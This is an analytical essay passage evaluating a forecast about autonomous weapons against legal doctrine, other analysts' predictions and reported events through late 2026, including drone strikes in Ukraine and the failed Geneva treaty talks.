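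Corn acknowledges that current criminal law does not support his proposal. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, set out what a prosecutor must prove under the statute of the International Criminal Court. The accused must have had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crimes, known or had a duty to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures. The crimes must also have resulted from the accused's failure to exercise proper control. An official who approved a weapon years earlier commands neither the weapon nor the unit that launched it. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that command responsibility does not apply to people who authorize weapons for military use.

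They also reject Corn's reason for moving the liability. In their view, a commander can often control an autonomous cyber weapon much as he controls soldiers, by limiting its targets, correcting its code or withdrawing it. They accept that this control is doubtful when the weapon acts too fast to supervise or enters a network where its commander can't reach it. Corn's truly autonomous weapon would resemble these difficult cases.

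Another obstacle is that many procurement officials are civilians. Under the court's statute, a military commander can be convicted if he should have known of crimes, but a civilian superior must have known of them or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Destroying the weather radar also might not be a crime at all. A soldier who attacked it in the honest belief that it was military would normally lack the intent that a war crime requires, and a machine has no intent in the ordinary sense. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the wrongful act should be enough to trigger command responsibility, but a court might not agree.

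A legislature could avoid most of these problems by creating a separate offense of recklessly or negligently approving a weapon. This would keep the incentive Corn wants without treating purchasing officials as commanders. Prosecutors would still have to connect a flaw in the approval process to a particular death, and Bo warns that this may be impossible when nobody can explain how the AI reached its decision.

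### Whether engineers can "debug" a learned weapon

Corn's stricter standard depends on his claim that experts should be able to "debug" a weapon's AI to a degree of certainty well beyond anything possible with people. Engineers can often debug conventional software by tracing a fault to particular instructions and rewriting them. But a modern image-recognition system learns from examples and stores what it learns as a very large set of numbers, so there is usually no single instruction that makes it mistake a weather radar for a military one. Engineers can train it on more weather radars, but this may change its behavior in other cases.

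Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe why AI-based autonomous weapons are hard to validate. Performance can fall quickly in conditions outside the training data, even when the differences would seem irrelevant to a person. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might do badly in the tropics. A weapon's accuracy can also decline during its service. Because the models are partly opaque, inspectors may miss these failures or be unable to explain them. The older Harpy, which follows radar signals, behaves much more predictably.

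Corn is right that testers can run copies of the same software through thousands of simulated attacks, which they could never do with a soldier. They can learn a great deal from this about how the software behaves in those conditions. But he goes too far when he treats the results as certainty about a war that nobody has simulated, against an enemy who will look for whatever the testers missed.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend testing under unfamiliar conditions, studying failures and monitoring weapons after deployment. They criticize the US directive on autonomous weapons for not defining how large a software update must be before the weapon needs a new review. Under their advice, approval before fielding can no longer be the decisive check in Corn's scheme. Field commanders would have to report failures and stop using a weapon whose performance had declined, so they would take back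 some of the responsibility that Corn wants to move to procurement officials.

Armed forces might be able to validate a machine-learning weapon that attacks launchers in unpopulated areas, as Corn would require. His requirement would amount to a ban on weapons that must assess proportionality in a city, until someone found a convincing way to test them.

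## How the forecast compares with other analysts' views and with events up to 2026

Most lawyers and analysts who wrote about autonomous weapons in the 2010s agreed with Corn that armed forces would want them, but they disagreed about why. The reason affects which weapon comes first. A state that fears casualties wants a machine for street fighting, while one whose drones keep losing contact with their pilots wants a drone that can finish its attack alone, which doesn't require it to reason like a soldier.

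### Small steps and broken radio links

In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, a 2012 essay for the Hoover Institution, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman predicted that lethal autonomous machines would "inevitably enter the future battlefield", but gradually. They expected better sensors and computers to make the machines possible, and expected demand to come from the faster pace of operations and from political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians. Apart from the faster pace, these causes resemble the ones Corn lists. Anderson and Waxman also describe how a state might move from a remotely operated weapon to an autonomous one.

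One of their examples is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers who fear snipers. The first version alerts a human, who decides whether to fire. The next version fires unless the human vetoes it. The designers then realize that an enemy could jam or hack the radio link, so they cut it and leave the robot to its own programming. Each change solves a practical problem, and no government ever decides to replace a soldier's judgment. The last change also gives a reason to remove a remote operator who was already safe, which Corn's argument does not.

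Schmitt and Thurnher gave jamming, staffing and speed as reasons to drop human control. On staffing, they cited an estimate that a single Predator drone needs at least 55 people. Their argument about speed relies on the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes the cycle faster leaves its enemy responding to a situation that has already changed.

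This is the usual basis for predicting an arms race, but Anderson and Waxman thought the race would mostly be over ways to counter autonomous weapons. They imagined a country, perhaps China or Russia, fielding a weapon that located the source of enemy gunfire and shot back without being able to take account of civilians. The United States would consider such a weapon illegal to use, so it would have to build defenses against it rather than copy it. A rival's autonomous weapon therefore doesn't oblige a state to build the same thing. But countermeasures can still increase autonomy, since jamming is one of them and militaries respond to it by building weapons that don't need a radio link.

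Incremental development also explains why Anderson doubted in 2014 that technology was heading toward the machines described in Corn's draft. Designers who solve one problem at a time will build a drone that can operate without a radio link long before they build one that can reason like an infantryman.

### Whether states can still choose

Gary Brown, a retired Air Force colonel who taught at Marine Corps University, went further than Corn. Brown's *Out of the Loop* (2016) calls opposition to autonomous weapons "not especially useful" because they already exist and states will keep developing them. He compares them to elevators that needed no operator. Engineers had developed these by 1900, but public distrust kept them out of use until New York's elevator operators went on strike in 1945.

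The comparison partly undermines his point, since distrust delayed the use of a working machine for 45 years. Elevators also don't face an enemy who is trying to deceive them. Brown has a better argument for the weapons themselves. A machine has no life to protect, so its owners can order it to take risks that they wouldn't ask of a soldier. At a checkpoint, it could shoot out the tires of a suspicious car and accept that the car might explode. But it would show that restraint only if a state chose to program it that way.

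Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's 2012 directive, asked in his 2018 book *Army of None* whether autonomous weapons are inevitable, and left open the possibility of choosing otherwise. He concluded from earlier attempts to ban weapons that success depends mainly on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it is, and how many states must cooperate. The prospects for a ban look poor on the last two counts, because autonomous weapons are useful and their parts have become cheap. Frank Sauer, a German political scientist, accepted in 2020 that armed forces would find the military benefits hard to give up, but thought that states could and should agree on a binding duty to keep meaningful human control, because the strategic and ethical risks outweighed those benefits. Sauer's view is compatible with most of Corn's forecast but conflicts with Corn's claim that substantial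 legal restrictions are unrealistic.

Gary Corn, also a former Army lawyer, wrote in 2024 that states had already crossed the line into autonomous weapons. Whether they had depends on how such weapons are defined. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, argue in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, that people use the same terms for anything from a cruise missile that flies without GPS to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. They think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. By that measure, states have been making weapons more autonomous for decades, since the United States fielded missile defenses in the 1980s that could detect and fire at threats faster than any human.

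Horowitz and Kahn also explain why weapons have not developed in the direction Corn expected. A computer on board a weapon usually does a narrow job, such as recognizing a type of vehicle. Large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, better match Corn's phrase about replicating human reasoning. But Horowitz and Kahn say it isn't clear how such a model would currently improve an autonomous weapon, and it would need far more testing. Armed forces use AI for broader analysis at an earlier stage, when staff identify and recommend targets and humans decide whether to attack. US Central Command used one such system, Maven, in its 2026 campaign against Iran.

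Some writers still call the military integration of AI inevitable, including Zampaglione and Castro (2026) in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*. They conclude, much as Corn does, that it needs strong governance. Their claim covers all kinds of AI, so it is far easier to defend than Corn's forecast about machines that replace a soldier's judgment.

### A Ukrainian test in 2024

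The best evidence so far about which of these forecasts was right comes from the war in Ukraine. The first reported case there is a Ukrainian test from around mid-2024, made public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown to the front line and switched on a "Terminator mode", in which AI searched a set area and attacked whatever it found. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the drones had no video feed or other link. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

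The evidence that these drones killed anyone is weak. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the company later sent human-piloted drones to inspect the area, found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. Nobody watched the attack, and soldiers on that part of the front could have died in many other ways. Kokhanovskyy also had a commercial interest in the claim, and he described the test at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal rightly says only that this would be the first publicly reported case "if confirmed".

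This case best fits the profit motive among Corn's three forces, since a manufacturer developed the weapon and then publicized it. But the publicity is not evidence that the army wanted more. Kokhanovskyy says his company hasn't repeated the trial. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones, with people making the key decisions. According to InternetUA, it is unclear how well the autonomous drones chose targets compared with human pilots. The commander's answer fits Corn's doubt that officers would welcome these weapons, though he was speaking publicly and had reason to stress his unit's care.

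### The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

The evidence for a Russian attack two years later is much better. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones struck a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators concluded that the drones, a model called Molniya, had chosen their final targets without a human.

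The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the drones was transmitting. Inside, investigators found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They said its code also showed what kinds of target its makers had trained it to recognize. In their reconstruction, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, and the drone then picks out something there, such as a propane tank. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

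All of these experts and officials were Ukrainian, and Ukraine has an interest in publicizing Russian misconduct. But reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the Nvidia module in each, although the article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

Jamming is the most likely reason for building a drone this way. A drone without a radio link has no control signal to jam, and it is harder to detect because it never transmits. The other explanations fit less well. A gas station doesn't move, so the attackers gained little from machine speed. Fear of casualties doesn't explain removing a pilot who is already remote. Russia was also more than four years into a full-scale war, so it wasn't in the early stage of a new crisis.

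A shortage of pilots may have contributed. Russia launched the drones in waves, and a force that doesn't need a pilot for each drone can launch more of them. But this is a guess, since Meduza mentions no such shortage. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia's computer isn't sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. This seems to fit Anderson and Waxman's account, in which the available technology keeps improving, better than Corn's, in which the profit motive leads developers to seek military buyers. Russia could use a cheap commercial part whose manufacturer wasn't trying to sell it a weapon.

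Jamming has also shaped the more common forms of autonomy in this war. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters in an operation called Spiderweb. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but according to Just Security, the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal. Meduza reports that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator has picked the target. Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the country has also been testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No deaths have been reported so far. This sequence closely follows the path that Anderson and Waxman predicted, but drones that strike independently had not been widely rolled out as of November 2026, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*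 (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

Even the Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify, though nearly every report calls it fully autonomous. If an operator chose that gas station and the drone selected only among the tanks there, the operator arguably selected a "specific target group", which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under US policy. Either way, it is not an autonomous weapon in Corn's sense. It could recognize a propane tank, but there is no sign that it could judge whether destroying the tank would help Russia's army or whether people were hiding nearby.

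### Use before validation

Corn would bar leaders from authorizing an autonomous weapon without reliable evidence that it will comply with the law. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 already required them to review new weapons. Neither state's reviews are public, but Meduza calls the Russian system experimental, and Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If Ukraine is right, Russia was testing the weapon on an inhabited city, where Corn thinks a machine needs the most judgment. A secret review might have approved the tests, but it couldn't have met Corn's standard if the drone had no way to detect civilians.

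The drone in the Ukrainian test also falls short, because Corn requires a weapon to recognize an enemy who is out of the fight. Kokhanovskyy said of his drone that "everything it sees will be killed", so in this mode it would attack a wounded or surrendering soldier as readily as any other. Its users apparently relied on their choice of area to keep civilians safe, as the Navy does with the Phalanx. That is reasonable where civilians have left the front, but it doesn't protect medics or the wounded.

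These cases support the prediction that states will use autonomous weapons but weaken the assumption that states will validate them first. O'Connell would point out that the cases don't make the weapons lawful. They also show that jamming makes it harder to catch mistakes later. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked, even after the strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armed forces to monitor AI weapons after deployment, but they would have very little to monitor when a drone sends nothing back and destroys itself.

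Anderson offered a partial answer to this objection in 2014. He wrote that commanders constantly rely on information they can't check, and that a crew below decks firing a missile at a set of coordinates can't check it either. But that crew's orders record where it aimed, whereas the operators in Zaporizhzhia, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, selected a category of target and not a victim. He thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if a weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, because international criminal law requires intent. Corn's idea of procurement responsibility would direct attention to whoever approved an experimental weapon for use over a city. That seems to be the right person to question, but no court has the power to apply Corn's idea.

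### American policy, and a supplier that refused

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its budget for the 2026 fiscal year, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. The request is limited evidence for Corn's forecast, because an uncrewed aircraft may still have a pilot on the ground who chooses every target.

The president and Congress have taken somewhat different approaches. President Trump's June memorandum ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive, while the Senate's draft defense bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on military AI and autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these rules partly to misunderstanding and to recent safety warnings from AI companies. If Congress passed them, a major military power would have accepted legal limits on these weapons without a treaty. That would show that a state can want a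 weapon and still limit itself, but it wouldn't contradict Corn, whose doubts about restrictions concerned international law.

The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic fits Corn's forecast less well. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk. In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense.

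Corn expected developers to push these weapons on armed forces, but in this case a developer gave up business and the armed forces objected. Amodei's reason was close to Corn's demand for validation. However, one company's refusal doesn't stop others from selling, and the dispute was about who sets the terms of use, not about a particular weapon. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the rupture partly to differing definitions. Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" for systems that take humans out of the loop entirely, while the Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon systems", also covers weapons that a human supervises and can stop.

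### How the Geneva talks ended

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on three years of work, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The group had agreed on how to characterize the weapons but not on a definition. A review conference in November had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

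Most of the states at the UN talks in Geneva wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favor halfway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish an agreement within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

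Delegates at the talks disagreed over individual words. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account, though Løvold writes for an organization that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning on Saturday, November 21, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The final text asks states to elaborate an instrument by consensus but doesn't settle whether it will be binding. They have until 2028, according to ABC News.

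Russia was the most open opponent and refused to accept even the word "negotiate". Løvold says the United States also worked to weaken the text during the week, as it had in September, and that both countries got what they wanted. China has taken a different position since 2018, when it said it favored banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. It defined these weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

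The outcome fits Corn's prediction that states would not accept a ban or substantial restrictions, but it is less encouraging for his alternative of testing standards and weapons reviews. None of the proposals that failed in Geneva called for an outright ban. Some drafts would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, and Russia and the United States resisted binding commitments even then. States could still write Corn's measures into national law, but governments that want to avoid restrictions have little reason to do so.

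The consensus rule also makes a treaty look less popular than it is, because one state can block what nearly a hundred others want. Løvold concludes that those states will have to pursue a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s.
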